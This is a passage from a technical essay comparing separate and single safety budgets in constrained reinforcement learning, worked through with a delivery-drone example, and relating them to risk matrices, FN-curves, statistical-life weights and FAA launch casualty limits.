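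With separate budgets, the scrape ceiling limits a to 0.5 and the crash ceiling limits m to 0.05. Both routes earn more reward than the safe one, so the drone maximises its average reward by setting a and m to their limits. It flies 50 per cent of its trips through the alley, 5 per cent along the motorway and 45 per cent on the safe route, for an average reward of 5 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 6.75.

The next table compares this with four single budgets. Except where D = 1, each total is just large enough to accept every policy that meets both ceilings.

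| Limit | Best policy | Average reward | Scrapes, as a multiple of the ceiling | Crashes, as a multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | 45% safe, 50% alley, 5% motorway | 6.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weights, D = 0.101 | 100% motorway | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| One crash counts as 10 scrapes, D = 0.11 | 45% safe, 55% motorway | 7.75 | 0 | 11 |
| Inverse-ceiling weights, D = 1 | 50% safe, 50% alley | 6.5 | 1 | 0 |
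| Inverse-ceiling weights, D = 2 | 100% alley | 8 | 2 | 0 |

With equal weights, the drone always takes the motorway. It has 0.02 harmful events per trip, all of them crashes. A developer who looked only at the total would see that the drone uses just a fifth of its safety budget. Training would not discourage this route either, because the Lagrange multiplier falls to zero when the total is below the limit, which removes the penalty for crashing.

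A developer might respond by counting a crash as 10 scrapes. An alley trip and a motorway trip then each use 0.2 of the budget on average, but the motorway trip earns more reward, so the drone uses its whole budget on motorway trips. Crashes still occur at 11 times their limit, down from 20 times.

Inverse-ceiling weights count a scrape as 10 and a crash as 1,000. An alley trip now uses 2 units of the budget on average and a motorway trip uses 20, so the drone avoids the motorway, which earns less reward per unit. With D = 1, the drone meets both ceilings but earns only 6.5, because using the crash allowance would mean giving up alley trips that earn more per unit. With D = 2, it always takes the alley and scrapes something twice as often as the table allows.

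The drone compares the routes by extra reward per unit of budget. Suppose one crash counts as ρ scrapes. The alley earns 3/0.2 = 15 per unit, and the motorway earns 5/(0.02ρ) = 250/ρ. These are equal when ρ is about 16.7. If D is the weighted sum of the ceilings and ρ is just below that value, the drone flies 35 per cent of its trips along the motorway and crashes at seven times the crash ceiling. If ρ is just above it, the drone flies 58 per cent of its trips through the alley, none along the motorway, and exceeds the scrape ceiling by a sixth. Because the policy jumps from one to the other, no finer adjustment of ρ makes the drone choose the table's mix of 50 per cent alley trips and 5 per cent motorway trips.

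The developer could also reduce D to 0.1 scrapes. With ρ above 16.7, the drone then flies half its trips through the alley, meets both ceilings and earns a reward of 6.5. No single budget that reliably keeps the drone within both ceilings yields a higher reward. Using one limit instead of two therefore lowers the reward by 0.25, or about 4 per cent. In this example, a cautious single budget reduces reward only slightly, whereas a generous one can allow crashes at many times their ceiling.

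The drone with D = 2 reaches the full overrun that the proof allows for two classes. This worst case is more worrying because maximising reward pushes the policy towards it. A learner uses its whole budget where it gains the most reward, which here is on scrapes. If the motorway's reward were more than 35 per trip, the drone would take it on one trip in ten under the same weights and total, and crashes would reach twice their ceiling instead.

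### Prices for scrapes and crashes

Solving the optimization problem with separate budgets also shows how much reward each allowed harm is worth. If the owner raised the scrape ceiling from 0.1 to 0.11, the drone could fly another 5 per cent of its trips through the alley and earn 0.15 more on average, so allowing one more scrape is worth 0.15/0.01 = 15. If the owner raised the crash ceiling from 0.001 to 0.0011, the drone could take the motorway on another 0.5 per cent of trips and earn 0.025 more on average, so allowing one more crash is worth 0.025/0.0001 = 250. These two values are the Lagrange multipliers of the limits.

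This price measures how much more the drone could earn by causing more harm, and is a poor measure of how bad the harm is. If the reward for a motorway trip were 15 instead of 10, the price of a crash would double to 500, although crashes would be no worse than before. The price of a crash also depends on the ceiling for scrapes. If the owner allowed 0.3 scrapes per trip, the drone could use the alley freely, so each extra motorway trip would replace an alley trip worth 8 instead of a safe trip worth 5. The price of a scrape would then fall to zero and the price of a crash to 100. If a designer used these prices as fixed weights in another task, the weights would still reflect the old task's rewards.

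Could the designer at least use the correct prices in the task they came from? With 15 per scrape and 250 per crash subtracted from the reward, the routes compare as follows:

- the safe route is worth 5;
- the alley is worth 8 − 15 × 0.2 = 5;
- the motorway is worth 10 − 250 × 0.02 = 5.

Every policy now scores 5, so all of them are optimal. That includes the policy that takes the alley 50 per cent of the time and the motorway 5 per cent, as the theory requires, but also the policy that always takes the motorway and crashes at 20 times the ceiling. A policy that solves the problem with separate budgets also solves the problem with penalties, but a solution to the problem with penalties may exceed the table's limits. Changing the penalties slightly doesn't help, because the drone always takes the motorway at 249 per crash and never takes it at 251.

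Using the same prices as weights in a single budget fails in a similar way. The total is D = 15 × 0.1 + 250 × 0.001 = 1.75, and the limit becomes 3a + 5m ≤ 1.75. But 3a + 5m is also the extra reward the drone earns over the safe route, so the safety budget now limits reward. The best reward is 6.75, the same as with separate budgets, and the drone can reach it by taking the motorway on 35 per cent of trips and crashing at seven times the ceiling rate.

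The equal rewards are an example of the duality mentioned in the first section. The best priced score plus the value of the allowances, 5 + 1.75 = 6.75, equals the best reward under the limits. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives conditions for this duality.

In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the reinforcement learning researcher Szepesvári (2020) calls the belief that the right penalty weights are enough to solve a constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". His argument applies beyond the example of three tied routes. Once the weights are fixed, the agent faces an ordinary problem with a single reward, which always has a best policy that never randomises. If every policy that solves the constrained problem has to randomise, then at least one best policy for the weighted problem doesn't solve the constrained one.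 He compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Every strategy wins the same amount on average against an opponent who plays all three equally often, but only the equal mixture leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Likewise, the constrained solution is the one among the tied policies that would still be best if someone readjusted the weights.

Szepesvári also concludes in the post that the reward hypothesis is limiting for anyone whose problem has constraints of this kind. The hypothesis is Rich Sutton's claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Two later papers support the technical part of his conclusion. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no linear combination of rewards leads to the desired policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue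 and colleagues, 2021) shows that a class of problems that includes CMDPs cannot be expressed with a stationary reward function, which depends on the state and action but not on time.

A reward that changes over time can succeed where a stationary one fails. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the penalties while the agent is operating, and they include the current penalties in the policy's input state. After too many motorway trips, the penalty for a crash would rise above 250, and the drone would switch to other routes until the penalty fell again. They prove that this process samples actions from the best constrained policy. Szepesvári also expects single-reward methods to remain useful inside a loop that keeps adjusting the penalties, as the training algorithms in a later section do.

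### Policies that have to randomise

Under separate budgets, the drone's best policy randomises, so otherwise identical trips can take different routes. If the drone had to take the same route every time, only the safe route would meet both ceilings, and the reward would fall from 6.75 to 5. Szepesvári notes that in general the loss from not randomising can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst.

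How much randomising is necessary depends on the number of limits. Any CMDP with finitely many states and actions can be written as a linear program, a problem in which the goal and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. For the drone, the unknowns are the shares of the three routes, and in larger problems they are the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. A linear program has a best solution at a corner of the allowed region, where each limit can add at most one action. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a version of this for discounted totals, and *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves one for long-run averages.

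The drone has one state and two limits, so it needs at most three routes, and it uses all three. With a single budget, there is always a best policy that uses at most two. An algorithm that returns only corner solutions will therefore never find the three-route policy, even with the weights 15 and 250, for which that policy ties for best.

Szepesvári mentions that randomising makes accountability and explanation harder, for example in automated driving. After a crash, the drone's owner would have to explain that the drone took the dangerous route because of a random draw. The drone could avoid the draw and keep the same averages by following a fixed schedule, taking the alley ten times, the motorway once and the safe route nine times in every 20 trips. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* proves that this kind of schedule is optimal for problems with one limit on a long-run average. It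 also works for the drone's two limits, because one trip has no effect on the next.

The schedule makes a weakness of the CMDP easier to see. On 19 trips out of 20 the drone cannot crash, and on the remaining one it crashes with probability 0.02, which is 20 times the ceiling. The owner knows in advance which trip that will be. Drawing a route once for each drone and never changing it gives the same average. In a fleet of 100 drones, about five would then fly the motorway on every trip. Altman's paper includes a method for computing the best policies of this type, which he calls mixed policies. All three cases have the same expected costs, so they are equivalent in the CMDP, although the people who live beside the motorway might care which one is used.

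An example in Szepesvári's post shows the same averaging across starting points. An agent starts on the left or on the right. On the right it automatically earns a safety credit of 1. On the left it can stay put or move right, which brings a reward of 1 and a safety debit of 1. The average safety score must not be negative. If 75 per cent of runs start on the left, the agent may move in a third of them. If 60 per cent do, it may move in two thirds. The agent may therefore take the unsafe action on the left twice as often when more runs start on the right, even though the reward and debit for that action are unchanged.

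Separate budgets don't prevent this. They stop one severity class from using another's allowance, but a safe trip can still offset a dangerous one within the same class. Aviation rules restrict such averaging. For example, a manufacturer can't spread a danger that exists only during landing over a ten-hour flight. The drone's owner could similarly limit the crash probability on each route separately. Neither the alley nor the motorway would then meet the table, since each exceeds one of its ceilings on the trips that use it, and the drone would return to the safe route with a reward of 5.

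### When no crash has happened yet

The calculations above assume that the designer knows the probability of a crash on each route. A learning algorithm has to estimate it from trips, and for rare events the estimate is usually zero. Suppose the drone always takes the motorway, so that it crashes at 20 times the ceiling, and the algorithm checks its limits after every 100 trips. The probability that a batch contains no crash is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. At 11 times the ceiling it is 33 per cent, and at the ceiling it is 90 per cent. After a batch without crashes, the estimated crash rate is zero, so the separate crash budget appears to be met, and so does any single budget unless there are too many scrapes.

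The rule of three, a common rule of thumb, gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not been observed. If the event happens at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5 per cent when λT equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After T hours without an event, the designer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/T. For the catastrophic ceiling of 10^-9 per hour, this requires the 3 × 10^9 event-free hours mentioned in the previous section. A single event in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10^9 hours. The drone's crash ceiling requires 3,000 trips without a crash. After only 100, the rule supports a rate below 0.03 per trip, which is 30 times the ceiling.

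The weights affect how visible this uncertainty is. Suppose the drone follows the best policy under separate budgets and the developer estimates a single total from 1,000 trips. With equal weights, the total is typically off by about 9 per cent, but this apparent accuracy comes from the roughly 100 scrapes in the sample. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains no crashes, and the total would be about the same with none or three.

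With inverse-ceiling weights, each crash in the sample adds 1 to an average that should be 2. Crashes now account for about 99 per cent of the variance, and the typical error is half of the total. So the weights that give crashes their proper influence also make the total very noisy. The effect would be extreme in aviation, where one simulated catastrophe would add 10^9 units and the total would contain no information about catastrophes until one occurred.

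With separate budgets, the developer sees a crash estimate of zero beside a ceiling of 0.001 and a sample of 100 trips, and can use the rule of three to work out that the sample is too small to show the ceiling is met. But separate budgets give the algorithm no more information about crashes. After each batch without a crash, it lowers the penalty for crashing, which makes the motorway more attractive.

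The designer can shorten the test by concentrating on dangerous situations. Only 5 per cent of the drone's trips use the motorway, so 3,000 ordinary trips include about 150 motorway trips. If crashes can happen only there, 150 motorway trips without a crash are as informative as all 3,000, and the test takes a twentieth of the time. This works only if the designer knows where crashes can happen. For integrated or complex aircraft systems, the FAA warns that exhaustive testing may be impossible because engineers cannot determine all the states a system can be in. The concentrated test will miss any crash that depends on an unlisted state, and so will the estimate in either kind of budget.

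## Risk matrices and the argument that harms should be added

When engineers can't estimate precisely how often a hazard will cause harm, they often use broad bands of likelihood. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other, and each cell has a rating from acceptable to unacceptable. Like a severity table, it treats likelihood and severity separately. But its ratings also imply comparisons between frequent small harms and rare large ones, and critics argue that such comparisons are reliable only if all harms are measured on one scale and added.

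### The matrix in MIL-STD-882

MIL-STD-882 is the US military's standard for finding and reducing hazards in its equipment. Revision E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), is still in force, as amended in September 2023. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the amended edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the most current, and an Air Force test centre cited it in rules from May 2026.

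Engineers first assign each hazard to a severity category.

| Category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness costing no working day | Under $100,000 |

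Environmental damage has a similar scale. One kind of harm is enough to put a hazard in a category, so a death and the loss of a $10 million machine are both catastrophic. Engineers then choose a probability level and look up the rating. The numbers below are examples from an appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10^-1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
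| Probable: 10^-2 to 10^-1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 10^-3 to 10^-2 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 10^-6 to 10^-3 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 10^-6 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

These probabilities mean little without a period of exposure, such as a flight hour or the life of a vehicle. For an aircraft that flies 60,000 hours, a probability of 10^-6 per hour is about 6 per cent over its life. A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only if the hazard no longer exists, which training and warning signs cannot achieve. A hazard that could kill someone is therefore never rated below Medium.

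The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. A separate instruction determines who that authority is, and a representative of the equipment's users must also agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Under the Department of the Air Force's (2026) rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, the test centre mentioned above, the commander of the complex accepts High risks. The head of a group or division can accept risks that the military standard rates Serious, and the head of a squadron can accept Medium and Low ones.

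The main difference from aviation's ceilings is that a higher rating in a matrix mostly means a more senior person has to decide whether to accept the risk. An aircraft manufacturer can't exceed the ceiling for a catastrophic failure condition by getting a more senior manager's approval. An organisation could turn the matrix into a severity table by refusing every hazard rated above Medium. Each catastrophic hazard would then have a ceiling of 10^-6, each critical one 10^-3 and each marginal one 10^-2, while negligible hazards would have none.

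The rules for Arnold also require engineers to separately assess harm to people, harm to equipment, harm to the environment and facility downtime. The stated reason is that a measure that protects one may do nothing for another. For example, an evacuation alarm can save the workers in a burning building but not the building. This is also a practical reason to use separate budgets in reinforcement learning, because a single total would not show which harm a change had reduced.

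### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

The best-known criticism of matrices comes from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examines how well their ratings agree with a numerical measure of risk. That measure is usually probability multiplied by severity, which gives the average harm. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the three conditions he sets:

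- **Weak consistency:** every hazard with the top rating has a higher numerical risk than every hazard with the bottom rating.
- **Betweenness:** a hazard whose probability and severity both rise steadily can't jump from the bottom rating to the top one without passing through a rating in between.
- **Consistent colouring:** hazards with equal numerical risk get the same rating. Rectangular cells make this impossible to achieve everywhere, so Cox requires it only for the top and bottom ratings.

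These conditions rule out most designs. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, and a cell with the bottom rating lies directly to the left of one with the top rating. They meet at a severity of 0.5, and both cover probabilities from 0.5 to 1. A hazard with a severity of 0.49 and a probability of 0.9 gets the bottom rating, although its risk is 0.44. A hazard with a severity of 0.51 and a probability of 0.6 gets the top rating, although its risk is only 0.31. Cells with the top and bottom ratings can therefore never share a border, so a matrix needs at least three ratings.

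Cox proves that every cell in the lowest-probability row and the lowest-severity column must have the lowest rating. The next row and column can't contain the highest rating. For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three ratings, this leaves only one arrangement, in which five cells have the lowest rating, three have the middle rating and one has the highest.

Even this matrix can put two hazards in the wrong order. If each band covers a third of its scale, a hazard with a probability of 0.32 and a severity of 0.98 gets the bottom rating, while one with 0.34 on both scales gets the intermediate rating, although the first has a risk of 0.31 and the second 0.12. The order is always right only when one hazard has the top rating and the other has the bottom rating. If hazards are equally likely to fall anywhere on the grid, this is true of just 12 per cent of random pairs. Cox estimates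 that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (e.g. less than 10 per cent) of random pairs.

Wide bands are part of the problem. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for military projects, points out that if each band covers a factor of ten, the risks within one cell can differ by a factor of 100. Some cells of MIL-STD-882E cover an even larger range. A critical hazard with a remote probability is rated Medium whether its average loss is about $1 or nearly $10,000.

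The military matrix satisfies weak consistency if one uses its financial bands and example probabilities. A Low hazard has an average loss below $1,000, while a High one has an average loss of at least $10,000. Comparisons with the ratings in between are less reliable. For example, a one-in-two chance of losing $90,000 is rated Medium and has an average loss of $45,000, while a one-in-fifty chance of losing $1 million is rated High but has an average loss of $20,000.

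Cox also shows that a matrix can be worse than guessing if severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. Consider a two-by-two matrix with both axes divided at 0.5, in which a hazard is Low if both its values are below 0.5 and Medium if one is above. Suppose every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.8. A hazard with values of 0.4 and 0.4 is Low, and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.16. A hazard with values of 0.7 and 0.1 is Medium, but its risk is only 0.07. Every Low hazard here has a higher risk than every Medium one, so anyone who followed the ratings would always deal with the smaller risk first. Safety engineers often face such a mixture, and severity tables are based on the same pattern, since they require worse outcomes to be rarer.

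Many published matrices don't meet Cox's conditions. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports on a review that found most of the published papers it covered had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones. Some researchers are trying to repair matrices rather than replace them. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a framework that derives several levels of public warning from probability forecasts, partly to avoid perverse warnings and to let forecasters check the results.

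### The fuel leak

One of Cox's examples compares two fuel leaks under MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the military standard. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives the numbers. The first leak spills 1 ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band. The first leak is rated Medium because an ounce of fuel is a negligible spill, while the second is rated High because 10 pounds is marginal or critical.

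But the first leak releases 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second. The matrix ranks them in the wrong order because the severity scale measures one spill at a time and the top frequency band has no upper limit, so a leak that happens 840 times a week falls into the same band as one that happens weekly. Under revision E, the first leak would still be Medium and the second would be Serious or High.

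Adding the ounces solves the problem because both leaks release the same substance, but this assumes that damage is proportional to the amount of fuel. If 10 pounds in one place could catch fire and a thin film could not, the second leak might be worse after all, and a designer would have to give large spills extra weight. Adding harms therefore works only to the extent that the scale used to measure them reflects how bad they are.

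### How people read a matrix

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends risk matrices for a quick first sorting of hazards and considers them easy for non-specialists to understand. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people understand them in two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. The first had 1,426 participants, with quotas to match the British population by age and sex.

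In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four descriptions of hypothetical flood risks. One group saw a standard matrix with rectangular cells, another saw one with square cells, and a third saw one whose cells grew larger towards the high end of each scale. The control group read a short paragraph instead. The likelihood scale had five bands, from less than 1 in 500 to more than 125 in 500, with each boundary five times the one before. Participants answered eight basic questions, such as which of two risks was more likely. They then answered 18 harder ones that required understanding that the steps on the scale were unequal, such as which risk's likelihood had been reduced the most.

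Sutherland and colleagues found that a matrix was not always better than text. The clearest improvement came in their second experiment, from labelling the bands with numbers that grow as the scale does, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. Cells that grow in size also helped compared with text, but less. These results suggest that some readers assume the step from band 4 to band 5 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2, which would make them underestimate the difference between the highest bands.

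The experiments tested comprehension among members of the public, so they don't show whether a professional would make better decisions with a matrix or without one. They do show a problem beyond the errors Cox identified, which is that even a matrix with perfectly consistent ratings can mislead people who misread its scale.

### A hundred acceptable hazards

Because engineers rate hazards one at a time, a risk matrix also doesn't show how their risks add up. Suppose a vehicle has 100 independent critical hazards, each with a probability of 9 in 10,000 over the vehicle's life. Under MIL-STD-882E, each is classed as remote and rated Medium. The expected number of critical accidents is 100 × 0.0009 = 0.09, and the probability of at least one is about 8.6 per cent. A single critical hazard with that probability would be rated High.

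At Arnold, a squadron head could accept all 100 hazards, and the commander of the complex would never have to consider their combined risk, although a single hazard with that much risk would need the commander's approval. The same is true of deadly hazards. If 100 catastrophic hazards each have a probability of 9 in 10 million, each is rated Medium, but together they are equivalent to one rated Serious.

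The UK Ministry of Defence warns that risk matrices don't help anyone understand the overall risk, and that an analyst can deliberately make a risk look smaller by "accident splitting", which means defining one safety issue as several accidents. Aviation's probability limits for individual failure conditions have the same weakness, as an earlier section showed.

Regulators can account for accumulated risk by adding up the risks within each severity class. The Concorde standard did this for catastrophic failures, and current US rules for rocket launches limit the expected number of casualties from several hazards combined. These totals don't require weighting one severity class against another, so the fact that risks accumulate is not by itself a reason to count scuffed walls and injuries in the same total.

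But harm also accumulates across severity classes. A robot that reaches the probability limit in every class does more harm than one that reaches it in only one, though both stay within the table's limits. Measuring the difference requires putting the classes on a common scale.

### Evans and Verlander's argument for expected disutility

The most direct argument for such a scale comes from research on accidents that can kill many people at once. Analysts often describe the risk from a chemical plant or a railway with an FN-curve, which shows the frequency F(n) of accidents that kill at least n people. They draw a limit line on the same graph and judge the risk tolerable if the curve stays below the line for every n. The line is a severity table with a separate frequency limit for each number of deaths.

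Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that criterion FN-lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They prefer to minimise expected disutility, a rule from statistical decision theory. Disutility is a number for how bad an outcome is. An analyst calculates its expected value by multiplying the frequency of each kind of accident by the disutility of that kind of accident and adding the results.

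Two invented plants illustrate the first objection. Suppose the limit line is F(n) ≤ 0.01/n per year. The line allows accidents with at least one death up to once in 100 years, those with at least ten deaths up to once in 1,000 years, and those with at least 100 deaths up to once in 10,000 years. Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on a line with this slope.

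| Plant | Accidents per year | Expected deaths per year | Within the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0011 with 10 deaths | 0.011 | No |
| B | 0.009 with 1 death, 0.0009 with 10 and 0.0001 with 100 | 0.028 | Yes |

Plant A exceeds the limit for ten deaths by 10%. Plant B reaches the limit at three severities without exceeding it. Yet B kills two and a half times as many people on average, and its worst possible accident is much larger, so aversion to disasters can't justify preferring it. Plant A fails because all its risk is concentrated at one severity, whereas B's is spread across several, each with its own allowance.

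The inconsistency appears when a company adds a unit to an existing site. Suppose it compares two candidate units by the largest share of the limit that each uses at any point on the line.

- Unit X causes 0.008 accidents per year with one death each, which is 80 per cent of the limit for one death.
- Unit Y causes 0.00006 accidents per year with 100 deaths each, which is 60 per cent of the limit for 100 deaths.

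On an empty site, the company would choose Y. If the site already has a tank that causes 0.00005 accidents per year with 100 deaths each, Y brings the total to 110 per cent of the limit for 100 deaths, while X keeps every total within its limit. The company would now choose X, although the tank is the same whichever unit it builds. Comparing expected deaths avoids this reversal. X causes 0.008 expected deaths per year and Y causes 0.006, and the tank adds 0.005 to both, so Y still has the lower total.

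A defender of limits could reply that this reversal is intended. If a community can tolerate only so much risk of a large disaster, a site that has used half its allowance can accept less additional risk. That seems reasonable if the limit marks a point beyond which harm becomes intolerable, but it's harder to defend if someone chose the limit for convenience, as with aviation's assumption of 100 catastrophic conditions.

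Evans and Verlander's rule is to minimise expected harm, which in reinforcement learning means a penalty instead of a limit, so it isn't a single budget either. Suppose the owner of the delivery drone from the previous section considers a scrape as bad as losing 10 units of reward and a crash as bad as losing 500. The safe route is then worth 5, the alley 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and the motorway 10 − 0.02 × 500 = 0, so the drone should always take the alley.

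This policy causes twice as many scrapes as the table allows, but by the owner's standards it is better than the best policy under separate budgets, which averages 5.25 on the same scale. The policy under separate budgets sends the drone along the motorway on one trip in twenty only because the crash allowance would otherwise go unused. A single budget has the same flaw, since it also gives the drone an allowance to use up. So the argument supports measuring harm as one sum, but not putting a fixed limit on that sum.

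### Ceilings are not exchange rates

To add harms of different kinds, a designer needs weights. One source is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses such a value to judge whether safety measures are worth their cost, and it values injuries as fractions of it. In its 2021 guidance, a critical injury counts as 0.593 of a death, a serious one as 0.105 and a minor one as 0.003, so about 333 minor injuries count as much as one death.

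Comparing these weights with aviation's ceilings requires some assumptions, because aviation defines its classes partly by the crew's workload and the loss of safety margin. Suppose every major condition seriously injures one person, every hazardous condition kills one person, and every catastrophic condition kills all 150 people on an airliner.

| Class | Harm per event, in deaths | Events per billion hours at the ceiling | Total harm, in deaths |
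|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 0.105 | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| Hazardous | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Catastrophic | 150 | 1 | 150 |

The probability ceilings for hazardous and catastrophic conditions differ by a factor of 100. This is close to the difference in harm if a catastrophe kills 150 people and a hazardous condition kills one. The match depends partly on the size of the aircraft. On a small aircraft, where a catastrophe might kill two people, the harm would differ only by a factor of two. The ceilings for major and hazardous conditions also differ by a factor of 100, but the harm differs by a factor of only 9.5.

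A single budget with the department's weights would have to allow 1,300 deaths per billion hours to accept every aircraft that meets the three ceilings. An aircraft that caused no other harm could then have 8.7 catastrophes per billion hours, almost nine times the ceiling. With inverse-ceiling weights, an aircraft could reach at most three times the ceiling in any of the three classes. Inverse-ceiling weights therefore approximate the ceilings better than the weights that best describe the harm.

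The exchange rate between two harms need not equal the ratio of their ceilings. An exchange rate describes how much of one harm a person would accept to avoid some of the other. A ceiling describes how much of one harm is allowed, and it may depend on what engineers can achieve or on past accident rates, as it does in aviation. Someone who allows themselves 20 cups of coffee and two glasses of wine a week isn't claiming that one glass of wine is as bad as ten coffees, and might not drink ten more coffees in exchange for giving up a glass. A designer who uses inverse-ceiling weights to measure harm mistakes the ratio of the ceilings for an exchange rate.

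### The case for keeping limits

Separate limits are easier to audit. An inspector can compare the number of injuries with its limit without first agreeing on how many broken parcels are as bad as an injury. With a single weighted sum, a company that fails the audit can dispute the weights, and a small change to them may reverse the result.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, favours expected payoff over matrices, but his earthquake example shows how much a risk assessment can depend on what the decision-maker counts as a loss. He models the cost of earthquake damage over 20 years for a decision-maker who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss. The expected payoff is about −8.4, so the risk is significant. If the threshold were above about 27.8 units, the expected payoff would be positive and the same earthquakes would pose no significant risk. Wall concludes that a risk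 assessment has to include the decision-maker's preferences. A regulator who has to treat many companies alike may see this as a reason to publish fixed limits.

Limits can also reflect an aversion to disasters. The rules for Arnold explain that the steps on the matrix's two scales are deliberately unequal, which "articulates hazard aversion". Some of the inversions that Cox would count as errors may therefore be intentional. Some evidence suggests that the public shares this attitude. In the flood experiments, participants tended to prefer reducing a flood's impact to reducing its likelihood when both options cost the same, and changing the matrix's design didn't affect this. But impact had no numerical scale, so participants may also have been making a reasonable guess about which option would prevent more damage.

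A sum of harms can also include aversion to disasters. If disutility is the number of deaths squared, one accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 10,000 accidents with one death each. But however large the weight for a disaster, enough reward or enough avoided minor harm can outweigh a small increase in its probability, whereas no amount of either can justify exceeding a fixed limit on that probability.

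The last argument for separate limits is that they don't require anyone to say what a life is worth. This is true when the designer writes them down, and it makes them easier for a public body to agree on. But once an agent optimises under the limits, they imply such a value. For the drone, allowing one more crash was worth 250 units of reward. An owner who knows this and keeps the limit has decided that avoiding a crash is worth at least that much, though separate limits let the owner decide this without stating a value in advance.

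## A single limit for rocket launches and separate limits for automated driving

Rockets and automated cars can both injure people who never agreed to the risk. The FAA, which licenses commercial launches in the United States, adds up the expected casualties from several hazards and limits the total. For automated driving, a group of researchers and engineers has proposed a separate limit for each severity class.

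### The limits on a launch

The FAA measures a launch's danger to the public by its expected number of casualties, meaning people killed or seriously injured. Section 450.101 of the federal regulations, *Safety criteria* in the continuously updated online eCFR, sets the limit at 1 × 10^-4, or one casualty per 10,000 launches. The operator adds up the expected casualties from falling debris, toxic release, and far-field blast overpressure, a pressure wave from an explosion that can break windows far from the launch pad.

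The same section contains several other limits.

| Who or what is at risk | Measure | Limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected casualties | 1 × 10^-4 |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 × 10^-6 |
| Neighbouring operations personnel as a whole | Expected casualties | 2 × 10^-4 |
| Any one of these personnel | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 × 10^-5 |
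| Aircraft | Probability of a hit by debris that could cause a casualty | 1 × 10^-6 |
| A critical asset | Probability that it stops working | 1 × 10^-3 |
| A critical payload | Probability that it stops working | 1 × 10^-4 |

The limit for the public as a whole excludes people in aircraft and neighbouring operations personnel, who work near the launch site but aren't part of the launch. The FAA adds together the risks from different hazards, but it sets separate limits for each group of people and for property. Written as a CMDP, the rule would have a separate cost for each row, so it is only partly a single budget.

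### From three limits to one

For rockets that fly only once, the FAA until 2016 limited each of the three hazards to 30 expected casualties per million launches. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined, which is the present limit of 1 × 10^-4 per launch.

The FAA explained its reasons most fully in its proposal in the Federal Register (2014). The old limits allowed a rocket to fly with 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of the three hazards, a total of 90, but not with 31 from debris and none from the other two. The FAA argued that the number of people a launch could seriously injure matters more than which hazard injures them. Evans and Verlander objected to limit lines for a similar reason, but they were concerned with accidents of different sizes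 rather than different hazards.

The FAA had first proposed a single total in 2000, at 30 per million. Commenters objected that this was too low, and the FAA had no historical data to justify a higher figure, so in 2006 it gave each hazard its own limit of 30. It also saw two technical obstacles to adding the hazards:

- Each estimate relied on its own cautious assumptions. For a blast, a cautious analyst assumes that everyone is indoors, where flying glass could hit them. For a toxic release, the cautious assumption is that at least some people are outdoors. Adding the results could count the same person in both places.
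- Debris, gas and blast injure people in different ways, which made the injuries hard to compare.

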